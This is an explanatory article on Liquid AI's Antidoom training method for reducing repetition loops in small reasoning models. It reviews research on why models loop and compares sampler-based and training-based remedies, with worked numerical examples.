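# Antidoom: Liquid AI's method for reducing repetition loops in reasoning models

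## What Liquid AI published, and what a doom loop is

Antidoom is a training method that makes language models less likely to fall into doom loops. In a doom loop, a model repeats the same span of text, typically until it reaches its output limit. The failure mostly affects small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Liquid AI, an American company that builds language models for phones, laptops and cars, published the method on 7 July 2026 in a post on its website, *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*.

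Sam Paech wrote the post, with contributions from Maxime Labonne, Leonie Monigatti, Justin Li, Sergei Tilga, Nathan Ranchin and Tim Seyde. The method adapts Antislop, which Paech and three co-authors had developed to remove repetitive patterns from language models' writing. Liquid AI released the code for the whole procedure, which generates responses, detects loops in them, and trains the model. It also released antidoom-mix-v1.0, the set of prompts it uses to provoke loops. Anyone with suitable hardware and an open-weight model can therefore try the method, and several people outside the company have.

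Liquid AI claims in its summary of the post that the method reduces looping by up to 90% with minimal disruption to the model. The post covers two models, whose loop rates fell from 10.2% to 1.4% and from 22.9% to 1%. Those are cuts of about 86% and 96%, so the 90% is probably a round number. The claim of minimal disruption is harder to check because it concerns everything a model does apart from looping.

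The first of the two models was an early checkpoint (a saved state from partway through development) of LFM2.5-2.6B. Liquid AI released the finished model four weeks later, on 4 August 2026, according to its *News and Updates* list of models. It has 2.6 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and it fits on a phone. Liquid AI's announcement, *LFM2.5-2.6B*, gives the company's reasons for building at this scale: a model on the user's own device costs nothing per use, responds quickly and keeps data private. Labonne (2026), the company's head of pre-training, adds in the talk *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models* that memory limits, latency and narrow tasks change how such models should be built. The memory limits are severe. The main text model in the company's newer LFM3 family, announced in October 2026, takes up about one gigabyte after compression,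 according to ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*.

A small model can partly make up for its size by writing more before it answers. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) presents the largest model in the LFM2.5 family, which has 24 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion for any one token. That makes it fast, and the company made it a reasoning-only model to turn the speed into better answers. But the extra text is useless when the model falls into a doom loop and repeats itself.

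### A trace that stops making progress

The working-out that a reasoning model writes before its answer is its reasoning trace. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers below 100 are multiples of 3 or of 5, but not of both. An invented trace might run like this:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both. So the count is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Wait, does that still include the multiples of 15? Let me check. So the count is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Wait, does that still include…

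The trace is one step away from the answer, which is 40. Its total of 46 still includes the six multiples of 15, so it only needs to subtract 6 again. The first pass is reasonable, and "Wait" is a sensible thing to write at that point, since checking is much of what a trace is for. But the check leads to no new working, and the text returns to an earlier sentence and repeats from there.

Harmless text also repeats itself: a proof restates an equation, a song has a chorus, and a program may contain twenty nearly identical lines. Counting doom loops therefore requires a detector, which is a rule for telling them apart from ordinary repetition. A model's loop rate is the percentage of its responses in which a stated detector finds a doom loop. Loop rates from different detectors or different sets of prompts are not strictly comparable.

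A response that never gets past its reasoning trace gives no answer, so it scores zero on a test question, however close the reasoning came. The model also uses all the tokens (words or parts of words, produced one at a time) it is allowed. For the 24-billion-parameter model, Liquid AI reports a speed of 184 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max chip and a context window (the most text the model can take into account at once) of 131,072 tokens. At that speed, a loop that filled the window would occupy the machine for about twelve minutes.

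An agent is a model that plans and calls tools to complete a task with many steps. If it gets stuck in a loop at one step, it never starts the next. Liquid AI promotes its small models for this kind of work, including background tasks that run around the clock and consume millions of tokens. Running a model locally avoids a bill for those tokens, but a loop still wastes time, and there may be nobody watching a background task to notice that it has stalled.

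### How a model picks the next token

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it processes everything so far, both the prompt and its own output, and computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In ordinary generation, earlier tokens can't be changed. A model can write "Wait" after a mistake, but the mistake stays in the text, and every later token depends on it.

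For simplicity, this example considers only three possible tokens just after "Let me check." in the invented trace. "So" would start the old sentence again, "Subtract" would lead to the answer, and "Then" could lead to either.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 2 | 66.5% | 96.4% |
| Then | 1 | 24.5% | 3.4% |
| Subtract | 0 | 9.0% | 0.1% |

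At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, which gives "So" a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. At temperature 0.3, dividing by the temperature stretches the logits to 6.67, 3.33 and 0. The exponential magnifies these gaps, producing 786, 28 and 1. The chance of escaping the loop by choosing "Subtract" falls from about one in 11 to about one in 800.

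The effect compounds. If the same three logits came up five times running, "So" would win all five draws about 13% of the time at temperature 1 and about 83% of the time at temperature 0.3. (In a real loop the logits do not stay put. They tend to move in favour of the repetition, which makes matters worse.)

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. In the example it always picks "So", and the loop can end only if the logits shift enough to give another token the highest value. Liquid AI says low temperatures are still the usual choice for reasoning models because they keep the traces stable and reproducible.

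Temperature changes the gaps between tokens' probabilities but not their order. Raising it makes "Subtract" more likely, but it also makes unlikely tokens more likely at every other position, including the many where the top token was right. Ranking "Subtract" above "So" at this position without affecting the rest requires changing the model's logits.

### Loops in a larger model

Liquid AI says small reasoning models are more prone to looping, especially in long traces and on hard problems. But larger models can loop too, as a 27-billion-parameter model did in an August 2026 study of a different topic.

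In *EXPCONCAD*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a system for text-to-CAD, which means turning a description such as "a flat plate with two circular through holes" into a program that constructs the 3D shape. Such a description leaves out many details, but the program must still place the holes inside the plate, keep them from overlapping, and cut them all the way through. The system prompts a model to plan the construction, then work out the missing dimensions and write the code. If the code fails to run, the model receives the error message and has up to three rounds to fix the code.

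Liu and colleagues tried the system with Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B and with OpenAI's GPT-5. Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until its budget ran out in 8.5% of samples, and in 10% with the full version of the system, which also gives the model lessons from earlier failures. GPT-5 produced no such loops.

Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5 differ in maker and training as well as size, and the study does not separate the effects of these differences, so it is not a clean comparison of a smaller model with a larger one. Both models ran at temperature 0 with a cap of 10,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues had switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so it was not running as a reasoning model in the usual sense. Its trace came from the prompt, which tells the model to think aloud, with phrases such as "Wait, let me check...", and to propose dimensions, test them and try again until they fit. Those instructions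 come close to describing the invented trace above. GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, worked in the same system without looping, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation, though it may well have raised Qwen's rate of looping.

Liu and colleagues associate the loops with limits in the model's reasoning, and report that loops were more likely on cases that needed complex reasoning. This agrees with what Liquid AI observed on mathematics and code. However, Liu and colleagues made the remark in an analysis of token use and ran no experiment on what causes the loops.

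The loops also did less damage here than you might expect from the rates. With Qwen3.5-27B, at most 2% of the final programs failed to produce a shape, so most samples with loops apparently still ended in something usable, presumably because the repair rounds gave the model another attempt. The loops did raise the average number of tokens. An assistant that gets only one attempt can't recover this way.

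### The method in outline

Antidoom changes the model itself, whereas a retry leaves the model as likely to loop the next time. The procedure first generates responses to prompts that tend to provoke loops. In each response that loops, it finds the token that starts the first repeat, called the rejected token. It then collects up to 20 alternatives that the model already scored highly at that position, called the chosen tokens. Finally, a training method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) raises the chosen tokens' logits above the rejected token's at that position, while keeping the model's other logits close to their old values.

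In the invented trace, the rejected token is the "So" that opens the second copy of the sentence. "Then" and "Subtract" could both be chosen tokens. Training would only make the model less likely to write "So" at that point. The model would still have to do the remaining subtraction itself, because training would not teach it that the answer is 40 or anything else about multiples of 15.

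## Why reasoning models start repeating and cannot stop

Liquid AI attributes doom loops to three mechanisms that work together. When a model is unsure how to continue, certain tokens are too likely to come up. Once a passage is in the text, the model becomes more likely to write it again. A low temperature then leaves the model little chance of breaking out of the loop. The company's brief explanation draws on earlier research, including two long studies of looping in reasoning models. Both studies report that repetition reinforces itself and that low temperatures make it worse. One of them gives a different reason why models start repeating, which affects how much a repair at a single token can achieve.

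### The tokens that start loops

Liquid AI calls a token "overtrained" when a model produces it too readily. Examples in ordinary prose are "delve" and "testament". One possible cause is training on synthetic data, or text written by another model, which can contain such words far more often than human writing does. In reasoning models, overtrained tokens include "Wait" and "Alternatively". These words are often useful, but a stuck model can also default to them and start the same reasoning again.

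The company counted which tokens began the loops of its early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint. These were the five commonest:

| Token | Loops it began | Share of all loops |
|---|---|---|
| " the" | 2,277 | 11.39% |
| " So" | 902 | 4.51% |
| "Alternatively" | 644 | 3.22% |
| "Wait" | 511 | 2.56% |
| " But" | 493 | 2.46% |

(The space before a word is usually part of its token. "Alternatively" and "Wait" have none, so they probably opened a new line.)

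The most common token on the list is an ordinary word that expresses no hesitation. It is also one of the most common words in English, so it would rank near the top of almost any count. Judging how risky a token is would require knowing how often it appears without starting a loop, which Liquid AI does not report. The five tokens together started about 24% of some 20,000 loops. A list of banned hesitation words would therefore miss most loops, which is a good reason to look for the starting token in each response separately.

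Other evidence also links hesitation words to errors. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that "alternatively" is more than four times as common in incorrect traces from Nemotron models as in correct ones. This is a correlation, and the word may be only a symptom of difficulty, since harder problems lead to both more wrong answers and more changes of approach.

### When the right step is hard to learn

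Pipis, Garg and colleagues look for the cause of looping in what a model has failed to learn (*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, 2025). They gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They allowed up to 30,000 tokens per response and used no repetition penalty (a setting that lowers the scores of tokens already used).

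They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times. A looser rule, which required a run of only 10 to appear 10 times, would have put one model's loop rate at 84% instead of 30%. But when they read the responses that only the looser rule caught, they found that nearly all were false alarms, such as responses where the model had good reason to repeat a piece of algebra.

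OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses at temperature 0, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B was distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that it learned to reason from traces QwQ-32B had written. If it had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly, it would loop about as rarely. Pipis and colleagues therefore conclude that it learned the traces imperfectly, and they call the differences "errors in learning".

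Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the 20 hardest problems, compared with 13% on the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they would now present it in plain text.

An example shows how imperfect learning can turn into a loop. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and goes back over earlier work the other 30%. Going back is easy to learn because it is the same move in every proof, while the right step differs from one proof to the next. Suppose also that there are five equally common kinds of proof, each with its own right step, and that the student cannot tell them apart.

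In general, let $p$ be the teacher's probability of the easy move and $n$ the number of right steps that the student confuses. The student gives the easy move probability $q_0$ and the right step for the $i$-th kind of proof probability $q_i$. Training adjusts these numbers to make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

Proposition 3.1 in the paper states where the minimum lies, given that the probabilities must add up to 1:

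$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The student matches how often each move occurred across all the proofs. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, it gives the easy move, going back, a probability of 0.3 and each of the five hard steps 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back is now the most likely move, even though the teacher gave the right step 0.7. Under greedy decoding, the student will go back, arrive at the same point, and go back again. Three confusable steps would be enough to cause this, since each would get about 0.23, which is still less than 0.3.

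Lowering the temperature makes the student perform worse, though it would help a model that had learned properly. By the softmax formula, a temperature of 0.3 raises the student's chance of going back from 30% to about 72% and cuts its chance of taking the right step from 14% to about 6%. A perfect copy of the teacher would take the right step about 94% of the time at the same temperature.

In this example, the student gives the easy move exactly the probability it had in the training data, and no move is overtrained. The easy move is the most likely because the student has divided the probability of the right step among five candidates.

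Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a toy task. The model receives a scrambled list of connections between points on a map, which has a start, a junction and five branches. It must walk from the start to a goal at the end of one branch, and the only hard decision is which branch to take at the junction. The training walks move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. A transformer (the standard design for language models) with about 85 million parameters never learned to choose the right branch. Under greedy decoding it mostly bounced between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. When the researchers shortened the branches, the model could learn the choice and the looping almost disappeared.

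These figures come from the current, corrected version of the paper. Training examples vary in length, so software fills up the short ones with padding tokens that the model is supposed to ignore. In the original toy experiments, a set-up mistake left the padding unmasked. After Taehyun Kim pointed this out, Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models. This changed their results on how much the models overrate the jump back to the start and, in one version of the task, on how strongly repetition reinforces itself. They report that the main conclusions still hold. The mistake did not affect the AIME tests, which used models that other developers had already trained.

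### Mistakes that come back

A model can also loop when none of its choices is hard. In another version of the toy task, the training walks pick a branch at random, follow it to the end, return to the start if the goal isn't there, and try again. A perfect learner would give each of the five branches a probability of 0.2. The trained model comes close but gives one branch a slightly higher probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so the model chooses that branch every time.

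The model's favourite branch stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. A changing preference would have done little harm, because the model would soon have tried every branch. Instead, it took its most-visited branch almost 12 times on average, and it found the goal in 44% of tests. To check whether the model was merely copying its previous choice, Pipis and colleagues also tracked its second favourite, which greedy decoding never selects. The second favourite stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, so at least part of the bias is learned.

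They saw something similar in a real trace. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It started well, then made a mistake about the last digit and ran into a contradiction. It noticed this, started again, and made the same mistake, several times over.

Raising the temperature above 0 fixes this kind of loop. Accuracy on the toy task rose to about 99% at every nonzero temperature tested, and at temperature 1 the model's walks were as short as its teacher's. Temperature helps much less when the right step is hard to learn. One variant of the first toy task uses training walks that sometimes explore wrong branches. On this variant, the model at temperature 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, 2.74 times as many as a perfect learner. It reached the goal 72% of the time, while the teacher nearly always did.

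For this reason Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Randomness gets the model out of the loop, but it doesn't correct the probability the model learned for the right step. The real models behaved the same way. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker students had mostly stopped looping but still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B.

### How repetition feeds itself

Leaning towards the wrong move explains why a model repeats a step once or twice, but not why a doom loop can fill the whole output budget. In real traces, Pipis and colleagues found that the probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins, but the probability of the top token climbs towards 1 as the loop continues.

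A model can learn this behavior from very little data. Some texts repeat a passage many times, and after several copies the best prediction is usually another copy. To imitate this, Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand training walks in the toy task with a walk that only loops. The model behaved almost as before at the start of a walk, but once it had looped for a while, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1. At temperature 0.2, the average number of jumps back rose from about 6 to about 34.

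In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model as it loops. To produce enough loops, they built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that need very long solutions. Some require exact arithmetic, such as calculating 1 divided by 13,631 to 350 decimal places, and others require long chains of logic, such as deciding which of 30 people in a circle are lying.

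They distinguish numerical loops, in which a model repeats digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, while statement loops came mainly from reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, had similar rates of numerical loops, at 19% and 18%. But the reasoning model had a 37% rate of statement loops, while the chat model had none. This fits the explanation that Pipis and colleagues give for a similar gap in their own tests, which is that reasoning traces are full of restating and backtracking, so either one is always an easy next step for a model trained on them.

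The rates for numerical loops may include some correct answers. Duan and colleagues count a numerical loop when the repeated digits run to more than 500 tokens, reasoning that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The correct answer is 9,999 with 700 zeros after the decimal point, which the rule could count as a loop. Statement loops don't have this problem, and they are much closer to the doom loops that Liquid AI describes.

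Duan and colleagues observed that when a loop began, entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell abruptly to almost zero. The model's internal activity at a given word also became nearly identical from one copy of the repeated passage to the next.

Duan and colleagues link the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Attention along the text is V-shaped, strong for the first few tokens and the most recent ones and weak in between. This does no harm in normal writing, but in a loop the most recent tokens are all copies of one passage. The model then draws mainly on those copies and very little on the earlier reasoning that might help it break the loop. They observed this pattern but did not change the attention to see whether the loop would break, so they have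 not shown that it is the cause.

Their other main finding is that ideas began to repeat before words did. They grouped the sentences of looping responses by the model's internal activity, which roughly tracks meaning, and found that the responses began to cycle through the same groups while the wording still varied. In this stage, words such as "But" and "Wait" appeared unusually often and received unusually strong attention. A detector that monitored the internal activity flagged 64% to 76% of statement loops, depending on the model, on average more than 1,300 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of responses that never looped.

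### Why sampling rarely breaks the loop

At any temperature above 0, the software can in principle draw a token that breaks the pattern. If a loop has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, the chance of completing another copy is 0.999^20, or about 0.98. Even this loop would not last long, because the software would draw a different token about once every 1,000 tokens. For a loop to fill a long token budget, the probabilities must rise further or the sampling method must exclude the alternatives.

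Both happen, according to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026). Chen and Wang wrote the repeated text themselves or took it from Wikipedia, so they could measure how strongly a model favors continuing a loop without waiting for one to occur. They repeated each passage up to 200 times and fed the result to 11 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After 200 copies of a sentence, the typical probability of the next repeated token was lowest in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.9975. It was highest in Gemma-2-9B, where the chance of any other token was about one in 66 million.

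A lower temperature raises these numbers. If a loop token has a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1, the softmax formula gives it at least 0.99999 at temperature 0.6. The model would then break the pattern at most about once every 100,000 tokens, and the context window of Liquid AI's largest LFM2.5 model holds only 131,072.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, and drops the rest. If the loop's next token alone reaches the threshold, it is the only one left, and the model has to continue the loop. Chen and Wang found that under this rule, 71% to 100% of the repeated passages, depending on the model, had no point in their last ten copies where the model could pick a different token. Without the rule, every passage had at least one such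 point.

But a token that could end the loop makes little practical difference if the model almost never picks it. Chen and Wang also let models write structured text such as tables and lists, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With its developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B repeated itself until it hit the limit in 59 of 360 attempts. With no tokens discarded and the temperature still at 0.6, it did so in 53. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced this to 24. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 54, 40 and 0. So temperature mattered more than discarding unlikely tokens.

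A model that leaves one loop can also fall into another. In one trace that Pipis and colleagues publish, OpenThinker3-1.5B stops restating how to form a word from two letters, briefly moves on, and then starts restating the question.

In the LoopBench tests, higher temperatures greatly reduced looping but did not end it. The combined loop rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 92% at temperature 0.1 to 62% at 0.6 and 19% at 1, although Duan and colleagues also let the model choose from more tokens each time they raised the temperature. For Phi-4-reasoning, the effect depended on the kind of loop. Its statement loops fell from 33% to 13% to 9% across the same temperatures, while its numerical loops rose from 20% to 28% to 39%.

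*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops. This does not fit well with Liquid AI's remark that reasoning models typically run at low temperatures. Liquid AI still found significant looping at 0.67, so staying in the lower part of the recommended range does not guarantee that a model will avoid loops.

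### Whether larger models loop less

In the AIME tests, larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. On LoopBench, however, Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size. They infer that loops come from the way models generate text rather than from a lack of capacity. Their figures are less clear-cut within a single family when the two kinds of loop are counted separately, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

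| Model | AIME, temperature 0 (Pipis and colleagues) | LoopBench, temperature 0.6: statement loops (Duan and colleagues) | LoopBench, temperature 0.6: numerical loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | not tested | not tested |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | not tested | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | not tested | 10.4% | 18.9% |
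| Qwen3-14B | not tested | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | not tested | 4.3% | 26.4% |

Statement loops become rarer with model size in both families, but in Qwen3 numerical loops become more common by about the same amount, so the total barely changes. The differences between families are much larger than the differences within them. At 32 billion parameters, R1-Distill-Qwen has eight times Qwen3's rate of statement loops, so pooling all the models would hide any effect of size. The two studies also used different problems and detectors, and Duan and colleagues ran the open models with a mild repetition penalty.

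For the loops that matter here, the evidence suggests that size helps, although the training method seems to matter more. The toy task supports the effect of size under controlled conditions. On the version with short branches, a one-layer transformer using greedy decoding jumped back to the start 53 times on average, a two-layer one 10 times, and a twelve-layer one never.

In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) studied a much simpler kind of repetition and found that it depended on model family but not size. Each model started with two random tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, with only the last two tokens as context. All four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, often ended up repeating one token forever, while three GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion, almost never did.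 Both families learned from the same collection of text, and six of the seven models reached the line break more often than any other token. The Pythia models then kept repeating it, while the GPT-Neo models went on to other tokens. This test is very different from a long reasoning trace, and as few as nine tokens of extra context can change the outcome. But the results suggest that a popular token causes a loop only if the model also tends to repeat it.

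### What a change at one token can repair

"Overtrained tokens" and "errors in learning" need different fixes. If a model loops because its training data contained too many hesitation words, a developer can rebalance the data or lower those words' scores where they do harm. If it loops because it never learned the right step, the developer needs to teach it that step. Pipis and colleagues suggest adding short hints to a teacher model's traces at the points that are hardest for the student model.

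A small model may well have both problems. In the toy task, the training walks jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The one-layer model failed to learn the hard move and also overrated this easy one, giving it an average probability of 0.53. The twelve-layer model gave it 0.29.

Antidoom lowers one token's score at the point where a repetition begins. In the example with five kinds of proof, that would amount to removing the easy move of going back. If its probability were split equally among the five hard steps, each would rise from 0.14 to 0.2. The model would then try one of the five steps, but it would still be guessing because it cannot tell the kinds of proof apart. A guess is right one time in five, so accuracy could still improve somewhat.

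This kind of change is better suited to the other sort of error, where a model repeats a mistake because it slightly prefers it to good alternatives that are almost as likely. In the toy task, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks by lowering the probability of each branch the walk had already visited by 0.1. Looping under greedy decoding disappeared and accuracy reached 100%. The comparison with Antidoom is loose, because they built in this preference from the start of training, whereas Antidoom adds one afterwards at positions where a model has failed. Still, the result shows that a modest change of preference at the right decision can be enough.

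It is less certain whether the first repeated token is the right one to correct. A model may start repeating ideas before it repeats words, so the problem may begin before that token appears. Pipis and colleagues cut a looping trace by OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue it five times under greedy decoding. The teacher never looped, while the student looped all five times. They then cut another trace at a later point, after the student had repeated the same reasoning several times and settled into its final loop. From there the teacher also looped all five times, so a sufficiently confused context can evidently make even a much better model loop.

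Training at the first repeat intervenes before most of the self-reinforcement, because there is only one earlier copy to imitate. If the model chooses another token there, the probability of repeating may never start to climb. But the model still tends to continue repetitions, so a loop that begins at a different token can still reinforce itself. The alternative token may also lead to the same idea in different words, which a detector of exact repeats would miss.

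Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift after a different repair to Google's Gemma 4 models. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, they altered or switched off a few internal components that seemed to promote repetition when the models listed things such as constellations or the episodes of a television series. On held-out prompts and random seeds, detected loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses. With longer output budgets, though, the two larger models' remaining failures shifted towards endless self-correction. The models spent thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing a fact that they could not recall and that the edits could not supply.

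## Earlier remedies and their costs

Before Antidoom, developers could reduce loops either by changing how the software picks tokens while the model writes or by training the model further. Anyone who runs a model can change how tokens are picked at almost no cost, but the usual settings also suppress repetition that the text needs. Training costs much more but can work very well. By January 2026, Liquid AI had used it to bring one model's loop rate below 1%.

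### The repetition penalty

The simplest change to token selection, apart from raising the temperature, is the repetition penalty, which Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They wanted the model to answer factual questions with its most likely token, since a random draw might name Melbourne as the capital of Australia. But greedy decoding made the model repeat itself. Their compromise was to stay close to greedy decoding and lower the scores of tokens already in the text:

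$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/(T\theta_i)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(T\theta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ equals a constant $\theta$ if token $i$ has already appeared and 1 if it has not. Keskar and colleagues recommend a $\theta$ of about 1.2. (Dividing a negative logit would raise it, so common software multiplies negative logits by $\theta$ instead.)

Suppose a model is writing a program that adds up some numbers in a variable with the name "total". It has just written "return", and the right next token is "total", with a logit of 12. The token "result", which has not appeared yet, has a logit of 10.5. If these are the only two candidates and the temperature is 1, the penalty has this effect:

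| Penalty $\theta$ | Logit of "total" | Logit of "result" | Probability of "total" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 12 | 10.5 | 82% |
| 1.05 | 11.43 | 10.5 | 72% |
| 1.2 | 10 | 10.5 | 38% |

At a penalty of 1.2, greedy decoding picks "result", a variable the program never defined, so the program fails. Digits have the same problem. In a model that writes one digit per token, "7 × 11 × 13 = 1001" needs the digit 1 five times, and the penalty applies to every use after the first.

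The penalty is also weak against loops. A long reasoning trace soon contains nearly every common word, so the formula divides the logits of all the likely tokens by the same number. This is equivalent to raising the temperature from $T$ to $1.2T$, so under greedy decoding the loop continues unless a token that has not yet appeared has a high enough logit to be chosen instead.

A related setting, the frequency penalty, subtracts more from a token's logit each time the token appears. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (2025), Ginart, Kodali and colleagues tested both penalties on the reasoning models QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, with up to 24,000 tokens per response. Even the best repetition penalty left loops in up to about 4% of responses at low temperatures. Stronger repetition penalties caused more repetition. At 1.5, QwQ-32B degenerated into repetition in 53% to 90% of its responses to AIME problems,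 depending on the temperature, because the penalty had made spaces and full stops too unlikely to be chosen. The frequency penalty failed even at low values. It made the model repeat one token until that token's logit fell too far, then repeat another.

Liquid AI's Antidoom post describes the repetition penalty as a "band-aid" that can degrade performance, but the company still uses a mild one. The sample code for the finished LFM2.5-2.6B, in Hugging Face's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B*, sets the penalty to 1.05. That setting would leave "total" ranked first in the example above.

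### Penalising only a copied sequence

The DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") sampler operates on sequences instead of single tokens. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann proposed it in 2024, and several popular programs for running models locally adopted it. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues did not publish a controlled evaluation, *Don't Repeat Yourself*, until August 2026.

For each candidate token $v$, DRY looks for earlier places in the text where $v$ followed the same words that the text now ends with. It measures the longest such match, $n(v)$, in tokens. If the match is at least $L$ tokens long, it lowers the candidate's logit:

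$$z'(v) = z(v) - \lambda\,\beta^{\,n(v)-L}$$

Weidmann and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.8$, $\beta = 1.75$ and $L = 2$. The penalty is then 0.8 for a match of two tokens, about 4.3 for a match of five, and about 70 for a match of ten, which effectively bans the candidate. In the program above, "total" receives no penalty if "return" has not appeared before.

In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, DRY would act slightly too late to stop the model from starting the repeat. The first "So" follows "multiples of both." and the second follows "Let me check." Only the full stop matches, so DRY does not penalize the second "So". It penalizes the next word, "the", by 0.8, and the two words after that by 1.4 and 2.45. The model would probably depart from the old sentence after a few words.

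DRY also stops matching at sequence breakers, such as line breaks, colons and quotation marks. Without them, it would damage tables and dialogue, where the same labels repeat on every line. In a test on formatted text, DRY penalised tokens needed for the format at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them. But because a match can't extend past a line break, a loop made of very short lines receives only small penalties.

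On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 92.1% with no penalty, 92.0% with DRY and 88.4% with a repetition penalty. DRY also roughly halved how often models extended a sequence already in the text. These repetition tests stopped at 256 tokens, so they provide little evidence about reasoning traces thousands of tokens long. Weidmann and colleagues note that DRY does not stop a model from repeating an idea in new words.

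Ginart and colleagues tested a similar penalty, built from a file-compression algorithm, on long traces. The more a candidate token would help the algorithm compress the text, the more the penalty lowers its score relative to the others. With this penalty, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B had almost no loops, even under greedy decoding, and kept their benchmark scores. The penalty compares the latest 32 tokens with the 512 before them, so it would miss a loop whose repeated passage is much longer than 512 tokens. Still, the results are good evidence that a well-designed sampler can deal with most verbatim loops. However, the user's software has to support the sampler, and the model itself remains as prone to looping as before.

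Loops of rephrased self-correction are harder to stop. When Lazaridis and colleagues added a repetition penalty of 1.15 to their edited Gemma 4 models, more responses ended naturally, but the self-correction did not disappear.

### Unlikelihood training

Training against repetition goes back at least to Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token, $x_t$. Unlikelihood training adds a term that lowers the probability of a set of unwanted tokens, $C$:

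$$\ell_t = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an unwanted token adds about 2.3 to the loss if its probability is 0.9, and about 0.1 if its probability is 0.1. In the basic version, $C$ contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next one.

A second version trains on the model's own output. The model continues a passage, and every token in a repeated run of words counts as unwanted. This version matters more here because a model learns little about its own loops from text written by people.

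Welleck and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write 100-word continuations by greedy decoding. On average, 44% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. The basic version of their remedy, unlikelihood training, reduced this to 28%, and adding 1,500 updates with a second version reduced it to 6%. The model became slightly worse at predicting real text.

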